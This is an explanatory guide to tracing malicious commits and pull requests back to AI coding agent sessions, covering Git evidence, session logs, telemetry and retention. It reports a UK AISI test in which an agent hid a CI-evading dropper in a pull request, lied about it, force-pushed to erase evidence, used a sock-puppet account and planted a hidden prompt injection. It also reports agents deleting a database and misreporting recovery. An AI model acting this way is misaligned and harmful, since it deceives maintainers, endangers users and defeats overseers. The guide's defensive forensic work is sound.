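# Tracing Malicious Commits and Pull Requests Back to AI Coding Agent Sessions

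## What counts as code sabotage by a coding agent, and what must responders find out?

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and use version control. A developer gives it a task in ordinary language, such as repairing a failing test, and the agent works with little supervision, often proposing the finished change to a product itself. If someone later finds harmful code in that product, incident responders have to find out whether an agent wrote it and, if so, which run of the agent produced it and what caused the agent to write it. They rely mainly on the agent's log of its own actions and the project's history in Git, a widely used version-control system.

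### From a request to a release

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software around the model combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the software to perform one action. The software performs the action, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This loop repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool call. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model requests a command that prints the file. The software runs the command and adds the file's text to the prompt under the same identifier as the tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A session is one continuous run of this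 process, from the first request to the last action, and the session log is its stored record.

The agent's main output is the code it leaves on the machine. Its closing message ("I added the architecture.md you asked for") is also model output, and a responder has to check it against the tool calls. A "user" label in the log does not prove that a person typed the words. Codex gives each item in the prompt a role, such as "developer" or "user", which sets how much weight the model should give it. The "user" role covers what the person typed, instructions that Codex gathers from several other sources, and a description of the working folder.

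An agent's edits start as changed files on one machine. A commit stores them in the project's history as a snapshot with a description. A pull request proposes merging a set of commits into the project's main branch and lets other people review them. A release is a version that the project builds from that branch and sends to users. The more of these steps a harmful change has passed through, the more people and machines a responder has to consider.

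### What a commit records, and what merging does to it

An invented commit might look like this:

```
tree       9f2c...
parent     41ab...
author     Dana Reyes, dana at example.com, 3 March, 14:02
committer  Dana Reyes, dana at example.com, 3 March, 14:02

Fix timeout in login handler

Co-authored-by: Example Agent
```

The tree line identifies the full state of the project's files, and the parent line identifies the preceding commit. The author wrote the change. The committer created the commit and may be someone else who applied the author's work. The last line is a trailer, a labelled line at the end of the otherwise free-form commit message. Some trailers name a co-author, and others link to a session log.

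Git identifies each commit by an ID, a cryptographic hash of the commit's contents. Changing the contents changes the ID, and because those contents include the parent's ID, altering an old commit changes the ID of every commit after it. According to Git's documentation, commits never change once they exist, and "amending" one creates a new commit. The ID is therefore strong evidence of what a commit contains.

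A commit's author and committer fields are not evidence of who made it, because they are free text. Git reads the names, addresses and dates from settings that the user controls. It doesn't require names to take any particular form or use them for authentication, so anyone can commit under any name and with any date. ramimac's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* shows that GitHub can make a false name look more convincing, because it matches the email address in the commit to a registered account and displays that account's profile, whoever actually made the commit. Trailers are no more trustworthy, since whoever writes the commit message can add or delete them.

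A cryptographic signature is harder to fake because it requires a secret key. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, the service marks a commit "Verified" when it can check the signature. This ties the commit to a key but doesn't identify the person or program that used it, so an agent with access to a developer's key could sign as the developer. GitHub also keeps the "Verified" mark after the owner revokes the key, even on commits that a thief signed before the revocation. The verification record also gives investigators a time that GitHub sets and nobody can edit, unlike the author's date.

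How much of this evidence survives depends on how the pull request is merged. GitHub's *Pull request merges* explains that an ordinary merge keeps every commit and adds one that marks the merge. A squash merge replaces them all with a single new commit on the main branch. The person merging can edit that commit's message, so a trailer linking to a session log may be lost. GitHub's "rebase and merge" keeps the commits separate but gives each one a new ID and new committer information, and the rewritten commits lose their signature verification. A responder who searches the main branch for a commit ID from an agent's log may therefore not find it, even though the code is there. A pull request marked "merged" may not have met the branch's protection rules, because GitHub also applies that label when the commits reach the main branch by another route.

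A force-push is an upload that overwrites a branch's published history. A branch in Git is only a pointer to a commit, so the upload moves the pointer and leaves the old commits behind with nothing pointing to them. Git may eventually delete commits that it cannot reach from any branch, tag or reflog. The reflog lists where each branch has pointed, but Git keeps it only in the local copy of the repository, so the best trace of an overwritten commit may be on the machine that made it.

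### Sabotage and ordinary bugs

Code sabotage is a code change made to cause harm, whether the aim came from an attacker, from the operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent) or from the agent's own pursuit of its task. An ordinary bug can do as much damage, but it is not made to cause harm. Responders often cannot tell the two apart from the changed lines alone. A missing permission check looks the same whether the model overlooked it or removed it because of a hidden instruction. It helps more to check whether the task gave any reason to touch that file, whether the commit message describes the change honestly, and what the agent had read just before the edit.

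### Four possible origins

**Prompt injection** is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the design of the prompt, in which the developer's request, the project's files and data from outside services all reach the model in one stream, with no structural boundary between instructions and content. The planted text can be bland, such as a request to perform some step first "for debugging purposes". The team put 314 such payloads into files of coding rules, gave Cursor and GitHub Copilot normal tasks on five real codebases, and recorded the commands that ran. Between 41% and 84% of the attacks succeeded. The tests used 2025 versions of the products, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

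Two of their observations matter for tracing. Turning off the agent's direct access to the terminal did not fully stop the attacks, because the agent could write the malicious system calls into source files that developers would later run. In that case, the commit contains the malicious code. The agents also improvised. One agent, given a payload with a request for cloud credentials, first searched the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the home folder. The commands in a session log may therefore look nothing like the text that prompted them, and a search for the attacker's exact words can miss them.

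**A malicious operator or someone using a stolen account** can ask the agent outright for the harmful change. *Coding Agent Security*, a second-hand, vendor-sponsored survey by kenhuangus, reports that in June 2026 attackers used one stolen developer account to republish more than 140 packages of Mastra, a framework for building agents. The survey does not describe a coding agent writing that code, but a thief with such access could just as easily start an agent session in the owner's name.

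**An agent can cause harm in pursuit of its task.** According to the same survey, a Cursor agent was doing routine work in the test environment of a company called PocketOS in April 2026 when it encountered a credential mismatch. It searched the codebase, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the production database and its backups. No prompt injection was involved. The incident left no sabotaged code, and the agent's later explanation that it had guessed instead of checking makes this closer to recklessness than to sabotage. But an agent that removes a security check because it makes a test fail would also be causing harm to get past an obstacle to its task, and that change would be recorded in a commit.

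An agent's own explanation is weak evidence. After a Replit agent wiped a live database in July 2025, it first claimed that a rollback was impossible, which delayed the recovery.

A person can write harmful code by hand and list an agent as its author or co-author. Ramimac analyzes a January 2026 commit that used the name and email address of Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the software company Vercel, with a message that imitated a routine bug fix. The commit was unsigned and nobody had merged it, but it still appeared under a well-known GitHub project's URL because GitHub shares stored commits between a project and its forks. An impostor could enter an agent's name in the same fields just as easily.

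Different evidence would point to each origin:

| Origin | In the session log | Outside the log |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | A harmless request, then a file or tool result with an instruction in it, then the harmful edit | The issue, page or file that carried the text |
| Malicious operator or stolen account | A request for the harm itself | Login records that show the owner's usual device or a strange one |
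| Agent's pursuit of its task | A harmless request, an obstacle, and a harmful way round it, with no planted text in anything the agent read | The original task and the access the agent had |
| Impostor | No session that contains the edit | An upload from an account or machine with no matching agent activity |

Part of the evidence for an impostor, or for an agent that acted without outside prompting, is what the log doesn't contain, and this counts as evidence only if the log is complete. Bolin explains, for example, that when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, and continues from there. A log that held only the shortened version might no longer show an instruction the agent had read earlier.

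A single incident can also have more than one origin. kenhuangus reports that in July 2025 an attacker got a pull request into the code of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The pull request contained a prompt with instructions for an agent to wipe the user's system and cloud resources. Amazon shipped it in an official release with an install base of roughly 964,000 before withdrawing it. Amazon said the commands were too malformed to run in standard environments, but researchers disputed that. The people who investigated Amazon's repository were looking for an intruder, but a user whose files had disappeared would have been looking for the prompt the intruder had planted.

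### The responder's questions

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision of SP 800-61, the general incident response guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines an adverse event as anything with a negative consequence, and an incident as an event that jeopardises information or systems without lawful authority or violates the law or security policy. A crash after a bad commit is therefore an adverse event until analysis shows that it also meets the definition of an incident. An agent that oversteps its permissions can cause an incident without an attacker, because a breach of policy is enough.

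For a suspect change, the questions come in this order:

1. Is the code malicious? The guidance calls for a preliminary review to confirm that an incident has occurred and to estimate how severe and urgent it is.
2. Which session made it, if any did? This is part of establishing the sequence of events and the assets involved in each.
3. What caused it? Nelson and colleagues ask for the threats and actors behind an incident as well as its underlying root causes.
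4. What else did the session touch? They advise looking beyond the known targets, because a superficial search can leave the incident running elsewhere.
5. What must the team undo? The guidance treats this as eradication, which includes deleting malware and disabling breached accounts, followed by recovery, which includes restoring clean versions.

Each answer narrows the search for the next. Without the session, a responder can only guess at the cause and has no list of the other files and commands to check. Later findings can also answer earlier questions, as when a responder finds a planted instruction in the log and can then settle whether an ambiguous change was malicious.

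Clean-up destroys much of the evidence needed to answer these questions. Suppose a team finds a malicious commit, force-pushes the branch to remove it and wipes the developer's laptop. The commit is now unreachable on the server, and Git may delete it. Wiping the laptop also erased the reflog that recorded the commit's ID, and the session log if the agent kept it there. The team has therefore lost its best means of finding other malicious changes. Before clean-up, the team can preserve the commit by creating a new branch or tag that points to it, because Git never deletes commits that a reference can reach. Preserving the reflog and session log requires copying the files from the laptop. Nelson and colleagues ask responders to preserve the integrity and provenance of incident data, even when nobody expects a prosecution.

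Containment often cannot wait for the investigation. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that investigating thoroughly can conflict with returning quickly to normal operations, but warn that deliberately delaying containment gives an attacker time to compromise other systems. A team can immediately stop the agent, suspend its credentials and hold back the release, because none of these steps requires erasing commits or logs.

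## What does a documented case look like?

In July 2026 an AI agent spent more than a day trying to get malware into a stranger's open-source project. It was running in a test at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that evaluates advanced AI models, and it used Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work. AISI had set the agent a hacking exercise, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and given it open internet access, so the case is poor evidence of how often an everyday coding agent would do this. But the attack took the form of an ordinary pull request, AISI has publicly described the agent's sessions, and reporters have found one of the people who faced the attack on GitHub.

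### The exercise

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents were working on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which they had to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one, using 122 runs across seven models. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. They did not need to, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that access and the disabled safeguards.

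A mistake by AISI made the exercise harder. SC Media reports that some agents on the new, more difficult range received the prompt for the old one. AISI says the agents in those runs wrongly believed that they could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. Some agents with the right instructions also went beyond the scope, so the mistake only partly explains the behavior.

### From network traffic to the pull request

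On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had opened a malicious pull request on a real public project during one run. AISI declared a security incident. Within an hour of the alert, it had terminated every run and isolated the machines. It also cut off its own staff's access to four models, including Mythos 5.

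AISI then reviewed all 122 runs using automated transcript scans and manual expert analysis. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, took 17 of these actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs, took the other two in a single run. These figures do not support a comparison of the two models. The Hacker News points out that AISI's technical report does not establish that the models ran under matching conditions, and most of the 19 actions belong to a few connected chains, driven mainly by one Mythos 5 agent.

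The alert was partly luck. AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran, and its general network monitoring raised the alert three days after the unsanctioned activity across the runs began on 25 July. The agent had turned to Tor while trying to register GitHub accounts. When it failed GitHub's CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated sign-ups, it switched to a different proxy and met no challenge. If it had tried that proxy first, the alert might not have come when it did.

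### The pull request

The agent chose its target through a series of bad inferences. It searched GitHub for words connected with the theme of the exercise and found a repository whose name matched one. That led it to a second developer, whose email domain also appeared in the agent's DNS cache, a stored list of domain names that machines had recently looked up. The agent concluded from this that the developer's software was connected to the range. It planned to plant a backdoor in the software, wait for an automatic update to install it on a machine inside the range, and take control of that machine. Neither developer had anything to do with AISI or the test.

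The agent prepared more competently. It researched both developers, confirmed that one email address was live, and used the commit history to estimate when its target would be online. It then used an account named miraholt31 to open a pull request on myNetwork, a network scanning program. The request contained a working fix for a crash, which gave the maintainer a good reason to accept it. It also contained a hidden dropper, a small program that fetches and runs other malware.

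The dropper first checked whether it was running in continuous integration, the automated builds and tests that many projects run on new code, and stayed inactive if it was. GitHub had held those tests for approval, as it does for first-time contributors. If the maintainer had approved them, a pass would have been falsely reassuring. If merged, the code would have compromised anyone developing the program and, through the release process, anyone who later downloaded an installer.

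A bystander then posted a public warning that the pull request contained a hidden malware dropper. Reuters (2026) identified him as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas. He had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for open-source projects to help with.

The agent replied through miraholt31 that its code did not download or execute anything. It force-pushed a rewritten branch history to remove the evidence and replaced the payload with a new variant. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent publicly described the replacement as fixing an accidental mistake. SC Media reports that the agent's excuse was that the code was left over from private testing. The agent went through three generations of payload, replacing each one after someone caught it.

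The agent also created a second account, lbrandt-dev, where it posed as a German engineer who used the program and said it had reviewed the code and found no malware. Willison reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to post this endorsement "a few minutes after my rebuttal" to make it look independent. The agent then used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification.

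Demir told Reuters that the two accounts' arguments made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help him assess it, and then stood by his warning. The maintainer agreed and closed the pull request for security reasons.

The Hacker News reports that this campaign lasted 34 hours, which probably includes more than the time the pull request was open. Willison describes a 34.5-hour timeline in AISI's technical report, with the opening of the pull request as one of several events marked on it.

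### The attacks around it

While the pull request was open, the agent tried several other ways to get it merged. It filed an issue on myPhotos, another project by the same developer, with a prompt injection hidden in an HTML comment. The comment was invisible to people viewing the page but visible to AI agents reading the issue through GitHub's API. The text addressed agents that sort incoming bug reports and named Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. It used a bug report as bait and asked the agents to reproduce the bug by running a setup script.

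The agent sent both developers emails under false identities, along with five file transfers. Two carried payloads, and the agent used the other three to try to persuade the recipient to merge the code. SC Media reports that some of the messages were meant to steal GitHub credentials, which the agent could have used to merge the pull request itself. The agent also left a fake bot message for the next AI agent to find, saying that someone had approved the pull request and that it was only awaiting merge.

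One of these attempts partly worked. Someone who found the setup script suspicious tested it in a container, which briefly gave the agent full control inside that container. The agent listed the system's contents and planted a program to watch for GitHub tokens, though it never retrieved anything. The Hacker News says the same person then warned the maintainer, which suggests it was Demir. The container kept the script away from the rest of the machine, but the agent could still use the container's network connection.

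A separate Mythos 5 run used GitHub as a command-and-control channel, a means of sending orders to compromised machines. It placed the same malicious installer in 145 repositories and deliberately published an access token, a credential that lets a program act as the account's owner. Code from those repositories ran in at least 53 containers run by Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating the outside packages a project uses. AISI found no sign of an escape from these containers, and GitHub treats code execution in them as expected behaviour.

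Agents in three other runs, including the GPT-5.6 Sol run, found the published token and used it. The first agent did not cancel the token, and it left a README file with rules of etiquette for the others. GitHub eventually suspended the account, and SC Media lists an appeal against a suspension among the unsanctioned actions. Because the agents shared the token, the actions of four sessions, on models from two companies, were carried out through one GitHub account. The account name alone was not enough to tell which session had taken which action.

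### What each side could see

AISI traced the network traffic to the session log, and from there to the pull request. The log showed things nobody could have learned from GitHub, such as why the agent had picked this project and that the agent controlled both accounts. It also let AISI look for similar behaviour in the other 121 runs, and later in older test records.

Demir and the maintainer worked from the code and the behaviour of two accounts. They could establish that the change was malicious and refuse it, but they could not tell who or what had made it. Demir told Reuters that the obvious lies had convinced him he was dealing with a person. He learned otherwise when AISI contacted him. The motive was even harder to infer, because the agent wanted access to a simulated computer that only AISI knew about, so an investigator with only the repository would reasonably have looked for a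 criminal.

People with less evidence than AISI probably acted first. The agent was still running when it argued with Demir, and AISI shut down every run within an hour of its alert, so he must have posted his warning before the alert or less than an hour after it. AISI's logs contained more complete evidence the whole time, but nobody was reading them.

The two halves of the story were also hard to connect afterwards. AISI's technical report leaves out account names, repository names, domains and file hashes (short codes that identify exact copies of a file), so developers cannot use it to check whether they had contact with any of the 145 repositories, though AISI says it worked with GitHub to notify the users the model had interacted with. AISI and GitHub also removed what the agent had left behind, and GitHub suspended the fake accounts. Reuters had to reconstruct the exchange from archived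 GitHub messages and emails from the time. SC Media then matched Demir to "PERSON_C" in AISI's report.

### Did the agent know that its targets were real?

In August, AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. The log contains evidence of both beliefs. The agent ruled out an attack on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, because it would cause real-world harm. A few messages before it opened the pull request, it concluded that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". Yet it appears to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI was also working from summaries of the model's reasoning, which may not be accurate.

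In November, AISI published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which used unredacted transcripts and tested whether the agent's stated belief explained what it did. The researchers took the session at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change and used compaction, in which the software replaces a long session with a summary. They added up to 16 statements to the summary, which suggested or stated outright that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its tool calls. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

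After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 trials, including those in which it was still preparing to attack. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 trials.

This weakens the simplest explanation, that the agent attacked because it sincerely believed the maintainer was simulated. The agent's arguments for that belief were also poor. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it cited the presence of a CLAUDE.md file in 90% of its responses, but many human developers have this file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this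 "motivated reasoning" because the model tended towards whichever conclusion made its plan for completing the task acceptable.

The trials were simulated reruns, and much of the analysis depends on what the model wrote about itself. The results show how Mythos 5 tends to behave from that point in the session, but they are only indirect evidence of what caused the original attack. The researchers also had to correct the summary before using it because it described real people as "personas" and parts of the real environment as a "sim". A responder who read only the uncorrected summary would have taken in the agent's mistake about what was real along with the facts.

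The instructions may be partly to blame. Schneier (2026) read the exact prompt, which AISI published, and argued in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. AISI acknowledges that it never told the agents to avoid social engineering. The "DO NOT ATTACK" trials partly support Schneier, since an explicit ban stopped most of the attacks. It is harder to blame loose wording for the three that went ahead, although a ban in the main instructions might have worked better than one in a summary.

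In August, AISI also could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. For the follow-up, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. The lower rates are hard to interpret because Anthropic's newer models were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested on whether they would act within acceptable bounds. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also uncertain because it usually stated that its tool results were fabricated. None of the trials involved ordinary coding work.

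An independent review was still pending in November. AISI had said in August that it intended to work on one with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, and it was sharing the transcripts by the time of the follow-up. By then, Anthropic had published its own analysis of the case. Anthropic has a separate agreement with METR for an investigation of four incidents in Anthropic's own evaluations.

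## What records does an agent session leave, and how are they preserved?

AISI could reconstruct the attack on myNetwork because it had its own agents' logs. A company that finds a harmful commit may not know at first whether a log exists. Parts of the record may be stored on the developer's machine, with the company that hosts a cloud agent, in the employer's monitoring system, in automated test logs, and with the model provider. Each source omits different details, and the most detailed one is often kept for only a month.

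### Files on the developer's machine

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a transcript of each session in the user's home folder, at `~/.claude/projects/<project>/<session>.jsonl`, with one structured record per line. Anthropic warns that these files are unencrypted and contain anything that passes through a tool, including file contents and command output. The `~/.claude` folder also holds a history of the user's prompts and snapshots of files. According to *Lab Notes*, a blog post for incident responders, each record gives the time, the tool, the exact command, its full output and the working directory. In the author's lab, one simple request led to 97 commands, far more than a developer would remember approving.

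The user controls these files, and Claude Code deletes most of them after 30 days by default. In *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code*, tsukuboshi (2026) describes learning of this rule only after finding month-old conversations gone. Recent versions normally keep sessions of any age if the user started or last continued them in the desktop app. Users can also turn transcripts off, or delete one project's transcripts with a single command. An empty folder is therefore weak evidence that someone was hiding something.

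Some sessions also have a scratchpad, a temporary folder where the agent can write helper scripts without asking permission. It is stored with the operating system's temporary files, so a restart may erase it. A script the agent wrote and ran there would not appear in the commit.

Codex stores its logs by date under `~/.codex/sessions/`. *Where does claude store conversation history and session data on disk?*, a personal page, reproduces the start of a real Codex log from January 2026. The log's first record contains the session's ID, start time, working directory, Codex version and loaded instructions.

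Other agents leave similar files. Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected prompt logs from machines that ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that criminals had accidentally exposed these records online. Moonshot AI documents separate folders for its Kimi Code agent's sessions, diagnostic logs and input history. File locations vary by product and version, so a responder has to check every agent installed on the machine.

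### One session, entry by entry

The session below might have produced the invented commit shown earlier, in which Dana Reyes fixes a login timeout. Each entry would also include the session's ID and working directory, here `/home/dana/shop`.

| Time (UTC) | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 14:01:08 | Request | A request to fix the timeout in the login handler |
| 14:01:12 | Model message | A statement that the agent will read the handler first |
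| 14:01:12 | Tool call 1 | Read `login.py` |
| 14:01:13 | Result 1 | The text of the file |
| 14:01:40 | Tool call 2 | Edit `login.py`, replacing `timeout=5` with `timeout=30` |
| 14:01:41 | Result 2 | Confirmation of the edit |
| 14:02:03 | Tool call 3 | Run `git commit -a` with the message and trailer |
| 14:02:04 | Result 3 | Git's reply: branch `main`, new commit `3be91c2`, one file changed |
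| 14:02:09 | Model message | A statement that the timeout is fixed |

The edit call contains the old and new text, which a responder can compare with the changed lines in the commit. The Git command is an ordinary terminal command, and its result includes the new commit's shortened ID.

The commit may contain more than the agent's edits, because the `-a` option includes every modified file that Git already tracks, including any that Dana had changed by hand before the session. A search for edit calls alone can also miss some of the agent's changes, because an agent can rewrite a file with a terminal command.

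A request entry can also include stored instructions along with the person's own words. In *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a published session record, someone used a custom command to ask the agent to investigate a malicious commit. The request therefore contains a long set of stored instructions, and the person's own question comes after the label "ARGUMENTS". A responder who took the whole request for the person's words would misunderstand what that person asked for. After the question, the transcript contains a series of file reads, each with a path followed by the file's text.

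### Logs kept by a cloud agent's host

A cloud agent runs on a machine that its host supplies, so the developer's laptop may hold no transcript. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, the session log for the Copilot cloud agent shows the agent's reasoning and the tools it used. By default, anyone with access to the repository can read the log. Users can archive these sessions but cannot delete them. The guide gives no retention period, however, so it is safer to save a copy.

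When a Copilot session runs in an editor or terminal, Copilot copies it to the user's GitHub account by default, but the user or the organisation's policy can prevent this. The user can delete the session, and other people can't see it unless the user shares it.

The web version of Claude Code runs on virtual machines managed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Data usage* states that all outbound traffic from these machines goes through a proxy that logs it for audit. The user can delete a web session at any time, which permanently removes its event data.

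### Exported telemetry

Claude Code and Copilot in Microsoft's VS Code editor can send records of their activity to a server through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data. An employer that collects these records has a copy that an intruder on a developer's laptop can't simply delete, and the employer decides how long to keep it. Both tools leave this export off by default, so it helps only if someone turned it on before the incident.

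For Claude Code, Anthropic lists these fields and events, among others:

- a session ID, and a prompt ID that connects everything the agent did in response to one prompt
- the user's email address, if the user signed in with a Claude account
- an event for each prompt, each request to the model, each permission decision and each completed tool call
- the ID of any commit the agent made through its terminal tool, if the administrator has turned on detailed logging and the version is recent enough.

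The default events omit prompt text and command details. Detailed logging adds the commands but truncates long values in a tool's input, so a large edit may survive in full only in the transcript. Another option records the full requests to the model, which are the best evidence of what input the model received at a given step.

The permission events help establish who authorised an action, because they distinguish a person's click on "Yes" from automatic approval by a setting or saved rule. The identity fields are less dependable. A session that uses a direct API key has no Claude account, so by default its events identify only the installation and the session. Prompt events also include turns that Claude Code started on its own.

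A repository's settings file can weaken this record by turning off one kind of telemetry export, unless a higher-priority setting blocks the change, so it is worth checking when one project's telemetry suddenly stops. The file cannot turn telemetry on or choose where it is sent.

Copilot's telemetry fields can also be misread. Microsoft's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* defines `session.id` as unique to a VS Code window, so one value can cover several conversations. A different field identifies the conversation. The telemetry also includes the repository's current commit, which shows the state of the code while the agent was working, but not whether the agent made that commit.

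### Continuous-integration logs

Continuous-integration services keep a log of each automated run, usually with the commit, the commands and their output. The project's administrators control these logs, and the retention period depends on the service and the project's settings. The logs can show when a suspect commit first ran and on which machine. A clean run is weak evidence that a commit is harmless, as the dropper in the AISI case showed.

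Some projects run a coding agent inside these jobs. The transcript is stored on a machine that the service usually deletes when the job ends, so it survives only if the job uploads it. Claude Code can also run in this mode without saving a transcript. If the pipeline exports its own traces, Claude Code can attach the pipeline's trace ID to its events, which lets a responder match the agent's actions to the job that started it.

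### The model provider's own records

The provider of the model receives the prompts and produces the output, so it may have a copy after every local file is gone. Anthropic's periods vary widely:

| Record | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Claude Code used under a standard commercial plan | 30 days |
| Commercial use with zero data retention | Not stored after the response |
| Consumer account that doesn't allow training on its data | 30 days |
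| Consumer account that allows it | 5 years |
| Transcript sent with the `/feedback` command | 5 years |
| Transcript shared after a satisfaction survey | Up to 6 months |
| Local transcript captured by the Compliance API | 6 years by default |
| Claude Managed Agents transcript | Until the customer deletes it |

The Compliance API gives organisations access to records of their members' use of Claude. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it can hold transcripts from Claude Code sessions run on users' own machines, but not from sessions under zero data retention. A company that uses the API may still have a transcript years after it disappeared from a laptop.

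The relevant retention period for most commercial customers is 30 days, and a team may well find a sabotaged commit later than that. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* allows longer storage of API data where the company needs it to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. A customer can't count on either exception, so the responder should send a request to preserve records on the first day. The responder must also find out which company served the model, since Claude Code can use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

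### Where the record breaks up

One task can leave several logs. When a user resumes a Claude Code session without forking it, the session keeps its ID, but a different process numbers its telemetry events and can repeat earlier numbers, so Anthropic advises sorting by timestamp first. The `/clear` command starts a new session ID in the same running program, so one developer's work in a single afternoon can have two IDs.

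An agent can hand part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent. According to *Claude Code Internals*, an unofficial guide, Claude Code stores subagents' transcripts in separate files, so a responder who opens only the main file may find the subagent's instructions and final report but not its edits. Anthropic documents that in telemetry traces, a subagent's actions appear under the tool call that started it.

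Developers who run agents in parallel often give each one a separate working copy of the repository. Claude Code names its log folders after the path of the working directory, so each copy normally gets its own folder. However, according to Anthropic's description of the scratchpad, Claude Code replaces every character in the path except letters and digits with a hyphen, so `shop/api` and `shop-api` produce the same folder name. The working directory recorded in each log entry identifies the copy more reliably.

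Compaction creates another kind of gap, since an earlier instruction may survive only as a phrase in the summary. A responder therefore needs the entries from before compaction as well as the summary. Claude Code's telemetry records when compaction happened and the approximate size of the conversation before and after.

If an agent ran in a container or a short-lived virtual machine, shutting down that environment may destroy the whole record at once, including the transcript, the scratchpad and any commits the agent had not pushed.

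### Collecting the evidence

A collection for a coding agent follows the usual order of digital forensics, with some extra hazards:

1. **Stop automatic deletion.** Claude Code's clean-up runs in the background when someone uses the program, so nobody should open it to look around. If the machine must stay in use, an administrator can first raise the retention period in the centrally managed settings. Temporary machines should stay on until someone has copied their files.
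2. **Copy before opening.** The team should work from a disk image or a copy of the whole folder. Resuming the suspect session to ask the agent what it did could add new entries to the evidence.
3. **Hash the copies.** A cryptographic hash of each file, taken at collection, lets others check later that the copy hasn't changed. It cannot show that the original was honest, a problem for the later section on trust in logs.
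4. **Record clocks and versions.** The Codex log mentioned above has a file name with the time 23:39 on 16 January, but its first record has 04:39 on 17 January in UTC. Someone who mixed the two would place the session five hours away from the commit it produced. The software version matters because Anthropic treats the transcript format as internal and changes it between releases.
5. **Capture configuration and memory.** These include CLAUDE.md and similar instruction files, settings, permission rules, hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session) and connections to outside tools. Claude Code's saved memory can carry text from one session into another, and its clean-up doesn't delete those memory files.
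6. **Protect the secrets.** If the agent read a file of passwords, the passwords are in the transcript. Claude Code's folder can also contain the user's login credentials. The team should restrict and encrypt the original copy, remove secrets only from working copies, and replace any exposed credentials.

The agent's files should be kept with the machine's other records, such as shell history, process logs and network logs. In *Codex Red*, the security company Huntress describes investigating a Linux machine where a Codex agent had been active and at least two separate attackers had broken in at the same time. Without the agent's log, analysts could easily have mistaken its commands for an intruder's, but that log alone would not have shown the intruders' activity.

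### AgentDFIR

*AgentDFIR* is an open-source program that automates much of this procedure. It collects transcripts and configuration for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI, Copilot and several other agents. It can collect them from a live machine, a disk image, a container or an exported archive. It hashes files as it copies them and detects when an agent is still writing to one. The resulting package contains the raw files, details of the machine's clock and time zone, a list of collection failures and a log of who handled the evidence.

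The program then sorts the agent's actions by the evidence for them. It marks an action as "reported" if the model only claimed to have done it, and as "observed" if the transcript contains a matching tool call. It marks an action as "corroborated" only if there is independent evidence from the machine or network, such as an operating-system log. This helps in cases like Replit's, where the agent wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible.

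These descriptions come from the developer. The project's README cites no independent test, and its GitHub page showed only six stars, so the program had probably received little public scrutiny. A team could first test the program on a session whose contents the team already knows, and keep its own untouched copy of the files whatever the test shows.

### The OALABS investigation

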